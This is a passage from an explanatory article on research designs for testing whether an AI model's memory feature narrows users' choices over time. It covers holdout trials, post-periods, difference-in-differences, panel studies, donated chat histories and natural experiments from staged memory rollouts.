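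A company also has little commercial reason to measure narrowing. According to Kellogg Insight, Meta keeps its no-ads group to check whether too many ads are harming the product. An assistant developer would likewise want to know whether memory brings people back, and could end the trial once it had the answer. Outside researchers have more reason to measure narrowing, but they can't withhold a feature from a company's users. A researcher on the Facebook study told Kellogg Insight that an academic couldn't do such work alone, and five of the study's seven authors worked for Meta during the study. A company's null result would be more convincing if outsiders chose the outcomes and published the analysis plan before seeing the data.

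Consent is a harder question. Facebook's software assigned people to the no-ads group automatically, and no institutional review board, the committee that vets university research on people, reviewed the study. Withholding memory seems unlikely to do serious harm, since everyone used assistants without it until recently. But researchers would also have to analyze years of private conversations from both groups. The company could ask permission first and randomize only the people who agree. The comparison would still be fair, though volunteers may respond to memory differently from other users.

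The product will also change during a trial that lasts for years. Sigerson and colleagues note that many long experiments test a sequence of versions, and that inferring the effect of the final version is still an open problem. A holdout that began in 2024 would measure the combined effect of several kinds of memory. Holding out a new random group at each major update would help separate their effects, but it would withhold the feature from more people.

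### Predicting long-term effects from short trials

Companies rarely wait years for an answer, so they often predict long-term effects from short-term measures, called proxies. Suppose memory raises the share of repeated suggestions by 10 percentage points in a two-week trial, and that in older data, people who received 10 points more repetition had an entropy 0.03 nats lower a year later. The company would then predict that memory will lower entropy by 0.03 nats after a year. A formula that predicts a long-term outcome from one or more proxies is called a surrogate index.

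This prediction relies on strong assumptions. Repetition must have caused the lower entropy in the older data, but people with settled tastes may ask for the same things and get repeated suggestions as a result. All of memory's long-term effect must also come through repetition, which would be false if memory also led people to consult the assistant about more of their dinners. And the relationship between repetition and entropy must be the same with memory as in the older data. Sigerson and colleagues report that many of the experts doubted such assumptions held on their own platforms. On the music service Pandora, nonexperimental predictions of the long-term effects of ads were sometimes wrong even about the direction.

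The simplest proxy is the short-term effect on the outcome itself, here the change in entropy after two weeks. This often works well for business decisions. In 200 experiments at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95 percent of the time. The experts also thought that effects seldom reverse direction. But when Facebook weakened its filters against low-quality content for a random group, those users were more active after one month but less active after two years. In Pandora's experiment, the effects of ads after a year could be more than double those after two months.

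This shortcut is poorly suited to memory. After two weeks, an assistant has stored little about a new user, and any feedback loop between its suggestions and the user's choices has barely begun. The early effect could be close to zero even if the effect after a year were large. Sigerson and colleagues recommend using past long-term experiments to learn how proxies relate to outcomes, which requires at least as many experiments as there are proxies in the formula. No long-term experiments on memory and range of choice have been published.

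## Switching memory off to see whether the user has changed

Suppose a holdout cohort shows that people with memory end the year with a smaller range of dinners than people without it. Ana may have changed, either because she has come to prefer Thai food or because she has stopped thinking of anything else. Or she may be as adventurous as ever but choosing from a shorter list, because her assistant now suggests fewer kinds of dish. In that case her range would recover as soon as she switched memory off. The holdout comparison can't separate these explanations, because the two groups have had different experiences over the year and are still using different assistants.

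### The post-period

Google's search advertising team had a similar problem. A change to the ads immediately affects how often people click, and over several months people may also learn to ignore ads or pay more attention to them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that running a trial for longer doesn't separate the two effects. The learned effect is often much smaller than the immediate one, which shifts with the seasons and other updates to the search engine. Even a small shift can hide the learning, and the team found it "basically impossible" to correct for such shifts with a statistical model.

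In *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), Hohnhold and colleagues add a post-period to the experiment, in which both groups get the same ads after months of different treatment. What people see no longer depends on their group, so any remaining difference in clicking must come from what the treatment did to them. The researchers also compare the groups before the treatment starts, when both should behave alike, to check that the random assignment worked.

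In a trial of memory, the company would switch memory off for both groups at the end of the year. Switching it on for both wouldn't work as well, because the assistant would have a year of stored information about one group and none about the other. Researchers should also count only choices made in new conversations. If Ana reopens a chat from October, its text goes back into the context window, and the assistant can use her old preferences even with memory off.

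If the two groups still differ with memory off, the difference comes from the users, but their tastes may not have changed. People who have had memory for a year may have stopped stating their constraints, so they would get more generic answers than people in the holdout, who still type theirs out from habit. Researchers can check for this by also recording choices people make without an assistant, such as ordering from a printed menu.

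People may gradually return to their old range, so timing also matters. Suppose memory has lowered users' choice entropy by 0.15 nats, and the gap halves every two weeks once memory is off. The gap would average 0.13 nats over the first week but only 0.08 over the first four weeks. A long measurement period after the switch-off could therefore miss a real change unless researchers report each week separately.

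The first few days can also mislead because people may still be adjusting to the change. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on Microsoft's news homepage that replaced a button for Outlook.com with one for the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28 percent, then fell rapidly over the following days. The researchers believe users kept clicking because they expected the button to open Outlook.com. Similarly, people whose assistant suddenly loses its memory may spend a few days repeating themselves or trying to restore the memory, while the holdout notices no change. Discarding those days would help, but it would also discard part of the effect if it fades quickly.

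Google's experience suggests that post-periods can detect lasting changes in behavior. Hohnhold and colleagues report reliable and repeatable results, with stronger treatments producing larger changes. The quality of the ads people had seen also predicted changes in their clicking, which would be surprising if the gaps were only a fault in the experiment. Based on such studies, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. A memory trial could make a similar check by randomly assigning users to have memory for three, six or twelve months before switching it off. If memory changes people gradually, the gap should be largest in the twelve-month group.

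### Comparing long exposure with short exposure

A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends. To track learning during the treatment, Hohnhold and colleagues run a second experiment alongside the first. Each day, they randomly draw a new group from a large pool of users who otherwise see the ordinary ads, and give that group the treatment for one day. They then compare it with the people who have had the treatment from the start. Both groups see the same kind of ads that day, but only the long-treated group has had time to learn from them.

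Using this comparison, the team tracked ten changes to Google's ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Exponential curves with the same learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. These curves describe groups, so they don't show whether everyone changed a little or a few people changed a lot.

A study of range would need exposures longer than a day. If Ana cooks one dinner a day, a single day's record always has an entropy of zero. The briefly exposed groups would need memory switched on for at least a week or two, and each group would need enough recorded choices for a usable score.

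Sadeghi and colleagues propose a cheaper method that needs only the two original groups. It is a difference-in-differences estimate, which measures how much the gap between the groups has changed since the first period:

δ(t) = (T(t) − T(1)) − (C(t) − C(1)),

where T(t) and C(t) are the treatment and control averages in period t. As an invented example, suppose average entropy falls from 1.95 to 1.60 in the memory group between the first month and the twelfth, and from 2.00 to 1.95 in the holdout. The estimate is −0.35 − (−0.05) = −0.30 nats. Changes that affect both groups equally, such as holidays, cancel out.

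Difference-in-differences is also more precise. Sadeghi and colleagues compare it with a version of Google's design in which a new group starts the treatment in every period. With n people split equally among k groups, the variance of that design's estimate is 2kσ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of people's scores. The variance of the difference-in-differences estimate is 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n, where ρ is the correlation between a person's scores in two periods. A twelve-month study using the version of Google's design would need 13 groups and, if ρ is 0.7, about eleven times as many people as difference-in-differences for the same precision.

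In 1,000 simulated 14-day experiments with a true learning rate of 0.33, difference-in-differences gave an average estimate of 0.34 with a standard error of 0.05. The design with many groups gave 0.58 with a standard error of 2.1, so it gave almost no information about the rate. But the simulated effect changed only through learning, as difference-in-differences assumes. In practice, the immediate effect might also change, for instance because a treatment works differently at weekends. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate would count this as learning, though they say such effects are rarely large enough to matter much.

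The problem is probably much larger for memory. The immediate effect of switching memory on should grow over the year as the assistant stores more about each person, and it may jump when the company releases a better version. Difference-in-differences would count all of that growth as change in the users.

### When the assistant has learned too

Comparing long and short exposure has a similar weakness in personalized systems. Munro, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems*, show that Google's comparison gives biased estimates of user learning when the system also adapts to each person. While long-exposed users learn about the treatment, the system also learns how they behave under it. It has not yet done so for users who have just received the treatment, so the two groups get different products on the day of the comparison.

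Memory is an extreme case because its purpose is to learn about the user. After a year, Ana's assistant may have stored hundreds of facts about her. If someone else got memory this morning, their assistant has stored nothing yet and behaves almost like one without memory. A difference between the two users' choices could come entirely from what their assistants have stored.

Munro and colleagues propose designs that intervene in the personalization, varying what the system has learned about a person independently of what that person has experienced. This lets researchers estimate the two effects separately. In simulations, the designs recovered both. External memory suits these designs well because it is stored outside the model.

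### A crossed test week

At the end of a year-long holdout trial, a company could run a test week with four groups. Half of the people who had memory all year, chosen at random, keep it for the week, and the other half lose it. Half of the holdout continue without memory. For the other half, the company uses its memory software to build a memory from their old conversations, switches it on for the week, and deletes it afterwards.

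The average entropies in this table are invented for illustration.

| Experience over the past year | Memory on in test week | Memory off in test week |
|---|---|---|
| Had memory | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Never had memory | 1.78 | 1.95 |

The right-hand column, where nobody has memory, shows the change in the users. People who had memory all year score 1.80 and the others 1.95, a difference of −0.15 nats. The effective number of options is 6.0 for the first group and 7.0 for the second, even though both are using the same assistant.

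Each row shows the immediate effect of stored memory. Switching memory on lowers entropy by 0.20 (from 1.80 to 1.60) among people who had it all year, and by 0.17 among people who never had it.

An ordinary holdout comparison would have shown only the total difference between 1.60 and 1.95, which is −0.35. The crossed week divides this into −0.15 from the change in users and −0.20 from the assistant's current behavior. Switching memory off would therefore recover more than half of the lost range at once, and recovering the rest would depend on whether users' habits recovered. If the right-hand column had shown no difference, the whole effect would have come from the assistant's current answers.

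With the same invented figures, the simpler designs would overstate the change in the users. A user whose assistant had only just started storing memories, and had almost none, would score about 1.95. Comparing long with short exposure would then count the full difference of −0.35 as change in the users. Half of the difference-in-differences estimate of −0.30 would be real change in the users, and the other half would come from memory's immediate effect growing from 0.05 to 0.20 as the assistant stored more.

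The left-hand column gives a slightly larger difference between people with and without a history of memory, −0.18 instead of −0.15. Memory may restrict people more once they are used to it, but the two groups' stored memories may also differ. The first group's memories developed during a year of personalized suggestions and may contain some of the assistant's ideas. The holdout's memories come from conversations without such suggestions, in which people had to repeat their preferences and so may have left a clearer record of them. The right-hand column avoids this problem, and researchers could also investigate it by testing people with swapped or outdated profiles.

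The extra 0.03 could easily be due to chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 nats, as in the earlier calculations for a holdout, detecting the 0.15 difference in the right-hand column requires about 250 people in each of the four groups. Detecting the 0.03 requires about 12,500 in each, because it is a smaller effect and, as a difference between two differences, it includes noise from all four group averages.

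A week of dinners is also too little data, because seven dinners can't score above ln 7, or about 1.95, even if all are different. Researchers could ask everyone to plan the same 30 meals with the assistant during the week, which would give each person an equal number of comparable choices. For people who had never had the memory feature, researchers would also need permission to turn years of private conversations into memories, and the company would need to have kept those conversations.

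Random assignment makes all four comparisons fair at the start, but the test week can't correct for people who left during the year. If memory kept some people with narrow ranges from leaving, the resulting gap with memory off would look like a change in the users.

### What happened when students lost ChatGPT

No published experiment has run this test for memory, but a small study has examined what happens when people lose an assistant altogether. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 university students through seven consecutive days of creative tasks. Each day the students had three minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, and unlimited time to solve a product-design problem. Everyone worked alone on day one. On days two to six, 31 randomly chosen students used ChatGPT while the other 30 continued alone. Everyone worked alone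 again on day seven, which served as a post-period, and listed uses for a sponge in a follow-up on day 30.

Most of the improvement disappeared when ChatGPT was taken away. On day 6, the ChatGPT group's ideas scored 39.8 for novelty, compared with 14.8 for the control group's. On day 7, the scores were 17.6 and 13.0, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Liu and colleagues conclude that creativity returned to baseline, but their results are less clear. In one of their tables, the former ChatGPT users did significantly better on the usefulness of their design solutions on day 7 and on novelty on day 30, yet they report in the text that there were no significant differences on either day.

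The ChatGPT group's ideas also became more alike. Liu and colleagues converted the answers to embeddings and calculated how similar they were in meaning, where 1 means identical. The table shows the results for the object task.

| Day | ChatGPT available to | Similarity, control group | Similarity, ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 6 | ChatGPT group | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 7 | Nobody | 0.33 | 0.36 |
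| 30 | Nobody | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Most of the extra similarity also disappeared on day 7, when the gap fell from 0.15 to 0.03. But on day 30 the gap was 0.06 and statistically significant, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a lasting effect of the five days with ChatGPT.

This finding is also fragile. An effect of past use would normally fade, but this gap doubled after the students had stopped. A separate measure of how widely the answers were spread showed no difference between the groups on day 7 and a clear one on day 30. The follow-up used a single object, and similarity in the control group had ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 depending on the object. More than three weeks passed before the follow-up, and students in either group could have used ChatGPT in that time. If the significance test treated every pair of answers as a separate observation, it overstated the certainty, because each student's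 answers appear in many pairs.

*Creative scar without generative AI*, a later extension of this work by the same group, also reports that the gain in individual creativity didn't last, while similarity kept rising after people lost access. That makes the finding more worth pursuing, but replication by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

Neither result is about memory. The students in the 2024 experiment either used ChatGPT or had no assistant, so the comparison measures the effect of ChatGPT as a whole. Similarity between students also measures homogenization across people rather than narrowing within each person. An experiment to test memory would give both groups ChatGPT, let it store information about only one group, then switch memory off and measure the variety in each person's ideas.

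A wider review offers some support for an effect that outlasts use. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found that people who used generative AI produced slightly more similar work. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference version of the analysis, reports an average effect of 0.33 standard deviations. A few of the studies also gave people new tasks afterwards, and the similarity carried over, according to Dolan (2026) in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. De Rooij and Biskjaer call the evidence for this carryover preliminary because so few studies tested it.

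They compare the general effect to fixation, a familiar finding in psychology that seeing examples limits the ideas people have afterwards. Fixation could also explain how an assistant's memory might change a user. After a year of suggestions for Thai curries, Ana might think of a curry first even with the assistant's memory off.

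## Panel studies of recruited users

The company's logs can't show whether Ana still thinks of curry first when she plans dinner without opening the assistant. Researchers who recruit her for a panel study can ask what she cooked, whether she would have liked more variety, and which other assistants she consulted. They can also publish results that the company might prefer to withhold.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied 408 weekly ChatGPT users from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They found that 312 (76 percent) also used another AI service more than once a month. OpenAI's logs would cover only part of what these people ask AI assistants.

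Outside researchers can't withhold memory from a company's customers, but they can create a control group in other ways. They can pay users of a commercial assistant to switch memory on or off. This tests the real product, but participants know which group they are in, and some will change the setting back. Researchers can also build their own assistant from an existing model and use software to randomly assign who gets memory. This gives them full control, but participants have to use an unfamiliar assistant.

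People may get used to a research assistant fairly quickly. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai talked once a week to a plain chatbot that the researchers had built. At first participants rated it differently from their own companions, but the ratings began to converge from the third week. The ratings covered people's feelings about the chatbot and their talks with it, not whether they followed its advice. Only 84 of the 110 participants completed the fourth and final week, and those who left may have liked the chatbot less. The chatbot remembered everyone's earlier sessions, so the study can't isolate the effect of memory.

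### Collecting people's records

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, lets people obtain the data a company holds about them, which they can then donate to researchers. Karnam and colleagues collected their 300 ChatGPT histories this way. They paid $5 for the conversations and $2 for a survey, and accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

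These donors had written most or all of their messages before they heard of the study, so it can have had little effect on what they wrote. Karnam and colleagues contrast this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a chatbot whose users know in advance that what they write will be shared. WildChat also has too little data per user for most longitudinal work. Only 837 of its 2.6 million users met the same minimum of 100 conversations and 90 days.

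Exports can show how people respond to an assistant as well as what they ask. In the donated histories, the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11 percent to almost 50 percent. These suggestions were follow-up questions and offers at the end of an answer, and accepting one was enough for a conversation to count. The share would therefore rise if ChatGPT made more offers or conversations got longer, even if users had not come to rely on it more.

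Many people decline to donate their chat histories. In the first study that supplied Sehgal and colleagues' data, 767 of the 2,884 eligible people (27 percent) completed the study and gave their ChatGPT history. Months later, 425 of those 767 also shared their records of work on Prolific. They had used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't share (a median of 0.25 conversations a day compared with 0.26), but this comparison leaves out everyone who never donated.

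*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used a browser extension that exported people's Character.AI conversations and let them remove sensitive passages first. Compared with non-donors, the 237 donors had typically used chatbots for longer, disclosed more to them and were more often single. People who used chatbots more intensively or had higher well-being were less likely to donate. The researchers adjusted for these differences with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and uses it to correct the results.

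A randomized panel can avoid part of the problem by asking people for consent to donate their conversations before assigning anyone to a group. Refusals then limit whom the results apply to, but the two groups remain comparable. Deletions are harder to handle. If Ana deletes her conversations about a diet for a medical condition, she also removes a whole category of food from her record.

Researchers need other records to study choices made outside the assistant. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) describes 212 people in India who donated their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories along with their ChatGPT logs. A researcher could use such data to check whether someone's viewing narrowed at the same time as their requests to the assistant. No platform has a full record of Ana's dinners, so she would have to keep a diary, perhaps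 by answering a text message each evening. Diaries can cover almost any choice, but people forget entries and may leave out choices that embarrass them.

Years of conversations also reveal a lot about a person. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), software in each participant's browser removed names and contact details before upload. No automatic method reliably removes every identifying detail, and a combination of life events can identify someone without a name, so the researchers will not release even the cleaned text. A study of narrowing could instead publish each person's monthly counts by category, so that others could recalculate choice entropy.

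Researchers in Europe may soon get some data directly from OpenAI. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot with this status, and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). ChatGPT's search function must now meet duties including risk assessments, independent audits and data access (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). It is unclear how far those duties apply to ChatGPT's memory, though remembered details can affect how it words a web search. Even with access to records, researchers would still lack a randomized control group.

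### Two trials that randomized memory

In *Tailored to you*, a preregistered trial that Google DeepMind ran in 2026, 992 people talked to an assistant about their relationships on five consecutive days. The control group's assistant kept nothing from one day to the next. For the memory group, software summarized each conversation and put the growing summary into the next day's system prompt. From the first day, a third group's assistant had a profile of each person, which a language model had written from their answers to a long questionnaire.

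Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed UK adults through four weeks of weekday conversations with an AI assistant. They mainly studied how warm and friendly an assistant should be, which they controlled by adjusting the model's internal activity. They also randomized whether the assistant remembered earlier conversations, and whether people discussed personal matters or government policy. Software assigned each of these independently, so the mix of warm and distant assistants was the same, on average, with memory as without.

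| | *Tailored to you* | Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5 daily, 15–20 minutes each | 20 on weekdays, 5–10 minutes each |
| Groups compared | No personalization, memory, survey profile | Memory (999 people), no memory (997) |
| Topics | One assigned each day | Chosen from menus of 25 |
| People who started | 1,107 completed the first session | 2,028 signed up, 1,996 began treatment |
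| People who reached the end | 999 (90%) | 1,820 (91% of those who began) |

Dropout didn't differ detectably between the groups in either trial. The DeepMind researchers required participants to complete all five sessions. Kirk and colleagues let participants miss one session a week, and 78.6 percent completed every time point.

In the DeepMind trial, most changes appeared in all three groups. People felt closer to the assistant with each session, rated it as more competent and useful, and described their conversations as more intimate. Memory had no detectable effect on any of these trends. The researchers attribute the changes to repeated exposure, but the topics may have contributed. The appendix lists them in an order that moves from describing an ideal relationship to recalling a past hurt and planning a difficult conversation. If the sessions followed that order, later ones would have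 been more intimate with any assistant.

The assistant's memory may have led people to reveal more than they realized. A language model counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts about themselves that people disclosed. The count rose by 0.16 per session in the control group and by 0.25 in the memory group. The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of outcomes tested, and the difference between the groups' averages over the five sessions narrowly missed significance. If the result holds up, it matters for narrowing because an assistant that draws out more personal details can store more preferences.

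Kirk and colleagues found that memory had no detectable effect on how likable, engaging or helpful people found the assistant, or on their emotional and social health. But on scales from 0 to 100, people whose assistant had memory rated it 3.0 points more like a friend, as opposed to a tool, than other participants did, and rated AI assistants in general as seeming 4.5 points more conscious. The null results weren't due to people overlooking the feature, because when asked whether the AI seemed to remember previous conversations, they gave it an average of 83.6 points with memory and 33.0 without.

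Neither trial measured the range of participants' choices. The null results on appeal and closeness are not evidence that this range stayed the same, because people could enjoy two assistants equally while choosing among fewer options with one of them.

### What the memory group got besides memory

After each session in the DeepMind trial, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they would act on the assistant's advice. At the first session, the memory group scored 0.34 points lower than the control group, although its assistant had no memories yet. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.003).

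A better explanation is in a footnote. From the first day, the memory group's assistant had instructions to personalize its answers, and the control group's assistant did not. The memory group's assistant was instructed that it had the user's personal context, that very few of its answers should be generic, and that it should match the user's tone. In their discussion, the researchers suggest that people may resist advice from an assistant that seems to know them too soon. This could apply to the survey group, but on the first day the memory group's assistant knew only what people had said in that conversation.

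The change in the gap after the first session gives a rough estimate of the effect of memory itself. The gap changed by 0.02 points per session (standard error 0.025), or 0.08 points over the four later sessions, with a 95 percent margin of about 0.2 in either direction. Memory therefore had no clear effect on people's willingness to follow advice. This estimate assumes that the effect of the instructions stayed the same, which may be wrong if people got used to the assistant's manner.

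The assistant's instructions could also hide narrowing. The DeepMind prompt told the assistant to vary the personal details it used and not to fixate on one. This is sensible for a product, but it works against the effect a study of narrowing is meant to detect. A finding of no narrowing with that prompt might not apply to an assistant without it.

Kirk and colleagues likewise combined memory with an instruction to use it. Their summaries included advice the assistant had given earlier, so those suggestions could return in later conversations. A company deciding whether to offer memory may want to know the combined effect. To isolate the effect of memory, a study needs to give both groups' assistants the same instructions, such as to use any relevant information about the user in the prompt, but include no such information for the control group. Since long inputs can change answers by themselves,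 a third group's assistant could get an equal amount of text about no particular person.

The type of memory matters too. *MemBubble* (2026) used 1,000 simulated conversation histories to test how memory affects the diversity of a model's answers. GPT-6-Sol's diversity score was 3.67 without memory and 3.54 with the full history in its context window, but only 2.16 with Mem0, which extracts separate facts. Researchers who paste old conversations into the prompt might therefore find little narrowing, even if people using a commercial memory system were affected. Both trials used summaries, so their results might not apply to full histories or extracted facts.

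Studies of memory's effects need to randomize memory, because people's reports of whether their assistant remembers them partly reflect how much they like it. All 24 students in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) had ten daily sessions with a voice assistant that had memory, but how well they thought it remembered them depended partly on how familiar and enjoyable it had seemed in earlier sessions. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people whose assistants had no memory also rated the warmer ones 13.2 points more personalized than the distant ones.

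### Fixed topics and fixed schedules

The DeepMind researchers assigned the daily topic, so everyone had the same range of topics. Memory could still have narrowed the solutions people considered within a topic, but the trial didn't measure that.

The trial did include a task that could show a difference in range. On the last day, people listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip and could open a box of AI suggestions if they got stuck. Counting only plausible suggestions, people in the memory group accepted about half a suggestion more on average than the control group, though this too was an uncorrected exploratory result. The analysis covered how many suggestions people accepted, not how varied their lists were. Scoring the lists for variety would be an easy first step, although listing uses for a paperclip is very different from choosing dinners over a year.

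The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closer because people chose their own topics. If the menus let people return to a topic, the researchers could calculate each person's choice entropy from up to 20 picks and compare the groups with and without memory. With about 910 people per group at the end, and assuming the standard deviation of 0.6 nats from the earlier holdout calculations, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.08 nats, or 8 percent fewer effective topics. They don't report this comparison. A null result would be weak evidence against narrowing, because people picked each topic before the day's conversation began, so the assistant had no chance to suggest one.

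On a fixed schedule, everyone makes about the same number of choices, so heavy users don't seem more varied merely because they supply more data. But the assistant's memory could also narrow choices by making it so convenient that people consult it about more of their decisions, and a fixed schedule prevents this. A better panel would let people use the assistant as they like and add a fixed task for measurement.

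### Watching and paying people

People may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. Ana might cook something more interesting on days when she has to report it. If both groups keep the same diary, this raises both averages and mostly cancels in the comparison. It doesn't cancel if keeping the diary also weakens the effect of memory, for instance because writing "Thai again" for the fourth time prompts Ana to try something else. Researchers can test for this by having a random half of each group report every month and the other half only at the start and end.

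Paying participants causes different problems. *MemUse* required people to talk to an AI diary companion for at least an hour a month and write about 2,000 words. Before analyzing satisfaction, it excluded 11 of the 40 participants, nine because their ratings hardly varied and two because of template or AI-pasted text. In a choice task, someone who always clicks the first option would look extremely narrow if the options stayed in the same order, and someone who clicks at random would look adventurous.

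Participants may also use their own assistant to answer a study's questions. Sehgal and colleagues compared the times of workers' ChatGPT messages with the times of their paid studies. They found that 68 percent of the workers had used ChatGPT for an answer at least once, but only 1 percent of submissions involved it. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of those cases. More than half of the affected submissions contained AI content in a personal or subjective answer, such as one about an attitude or preference.

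One percent is too little to distort most panels, but in a study of memory the errors would be systematic. If Ana's assistant filled in her menu, it would choose based on her stored profile, and the researchers would record the assistant's choices as hers. Heavier ChatGPT users were also more likely to let the assistant do a task for them, and a panel of regular assistant users contains many of them. If participants donate their chat histories, researchers can check message times in the same way and repeat the analysis without the affected tasks.

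### A repeated choice task

No published trial appears to have randomized an assistant's memory and measured the range of people's choices. *MemBubble* measures the range of a model's answers, without human participants. *MemUse* followed people on topics they chose themselves, but all seven of its memory conditions included a summary of past conversations, so it had no comparison without memory. Its main outcome was satisfaction, which didn't differ between the conditions. The researchers released the conversations, so others could measure the range of topics, but not the long-term effect of any one condition.

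A panel could fill this gap with a task that everyone repeats each month for a year, starting before memory begins. Software would assign people at random to an assistant with or without memory, with the same instructions for both groups. The task would have three parts:

1. Without an assistant, people type ten dinners they might cook in the coming week. They see no options, so the list shows what comes to mind.
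2. Still without an assistant, they plan 30 dinners from a menu of 120 dishes, 12 from each of ten cuisines. The dishes change each month and appear in random order, but the ten cuisines stay the same.
3. They plan another 30 dinners by talking to their assigned assistant, with no menu.

The first two parts would show whether people themselves had changed. The free list is necessary because a menu reminds people of options, as the full catalog may have done in the experiment by Matz and colleagues. The third part would add the effect of the assistant's current answers. It comes last so that the assistant's suggestions can't influence the other two that month.

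The researchers could deliver the ingredients for one dinner drawn at random from each person's choices, to encourage people to choose carefully. They would use choice entropy to detect narrowing across cuisines, and the average distance in meaning between dishes to detect narrowing within them. Everyone makes the same number of choices, so most of the small-sample bias cancels.

If each group has 1,000 people at the end of the year and baseline scores correlate at 0.7 with final scores, the task could detect a difference of about 0.05 nats, or 5 percent fewer effective options. That should be enough for the third part, where the assistant can influence every dinner. The task could miss a change in everyday cooking, because in the earlier example an assistant that decided 15 percent of Ana's dinners reduced her range by less than 1 percent. A diary of real dinners, kept for one week every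 three months, would show how much people rely on the assistant and therefore how far the third part's results might apply to their everyday cooking.

Keeping 1,000 people per group for a year would be expensive. If the panel kept 91 percent of its members each month, the share that Kirk and colleagues kept over four weeks, about a third would remain after twelve months, so the researchers would have to recruit about 3,100 people per group. Fewer people might leave, because one task a month is less burdensome than a conversation every weekday. Even so, the analysis would need the same bounds for dropout that a holdout needs.

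The panel should include people who are new to AI assistants. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analyzed 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users and found that people's ways of phrasing requests formed early and quickly stabilized. The study didn't randomize memory, and it looked at wording rather than choices. But if habits of choice also settle early, a panel of experienced users could miss much of memory's effect, because many would have formed their habits with memory already on.

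## Natural experiments from platform changes

Most experienced users got memory long before any new panel could recruit them. But the companies released it in stages, so for weeks or months one group of users had a version of memory that a similar group lacked. Records from those periods can still be used to compare the groups. However, the companies chose who got it first, and they changed many other things about their products at the same time.

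### When memory reached which users

ChatGPT has the best-documented history. The table combines the dated updates to OpenAI's 2024 memory announcement with the *ChatGPT release notes*. Plus and Pro are paid subscriptions.

| Date | What ChatGPT gained | Who got it | Possible comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Saved facts, as a test | A small portion of Free and Plus users | Other users, if OpenAI chose the testers at random |
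| September 5, 2024 | Saved facts | Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise | Only people who turned memory off |
| April 10, 2025 | Use of all past chats | Plus and Pro | Free users, until June 3 |
| June 3, 2025 | Use of recent chats | Free | Free users in Europe, who had to agree first |
| January 15, 2026 | Better search for details in past chats | Plus and Pro, worldwide | Free users |
| May 5, 2026 | More use of past chats, files and Gmail | Plus and Pro | Free users, though a new default model came out the same day |
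| June 4, 2026 | Memories that update automatically | Plus and Pro in the US | Subscribers elsewhere, for a few weeks |

Only the 2024 launches introduced memory to users whose assistant had none. Everyone in the later comparisons could already have had facts saved by the assistant, so those comparisons can measure the effect of an upgrade but not of memory as a whole.

The European launches are useful because people with the same subscription got the features at different times or in different ways depending on where they lived. Subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland got the April 2025 upgrade later than others, and LatestLY quotes OpenAI's announcement that this later rollout was complete. The lighter version for free users came on automatically for anyone outside Europe who had memory enabled, but Europeans saw a prompt first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI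 brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025).

Comparing the users of different assistants is less promising. In Gaertner's chronology, Google's Gemini added saved information in November 2024 and the ability to use past chats in February 2025. Microsoft announced memory for Copilot on April 4, 2025, six days before ChatGPT's upgrade. Gemini users therefore had the past-chat feature about two months before ChatGPT subscribers did, but many people use both products. Anthropic's Claude could search old chats in 2025 and also began saving topics automatically in 2026. A study of that change would need its exact date for each subscription.

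On March 26, 2026, Google launched a tool for importing memories from rival assistants, which lets new Gemini users start with years of stored preferences. Normally an assistant's memory grows as people use it, so users with a lot of stored memory also have long-standing habits. A researcher could compare new Gemini users who imported memories with those who started with none. However, people who import their memories probably like personalized answers and may have settled tastes. Google could reduce this bias by offering the tool to a random half of new users.

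### Difference-in-differences

Sadeghi and colleagues used difference-in-differences on randomly assigned groups. Researchers can also use the method on groups that a company separated for its own reasons, but this requires a stronger assumption. The table gives invented average choice entropies for the months before and after ChatGPT's April 2025 upgrade.

| | March 2025 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
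| Paying users, upgraded in April | 1.90 | 1.78 | −0.12 |
| Free users, upgraded in June | 1.70 | 1.65 | −0.05 |
| Difference | 0.20 | 0.13 | **−0.07** |

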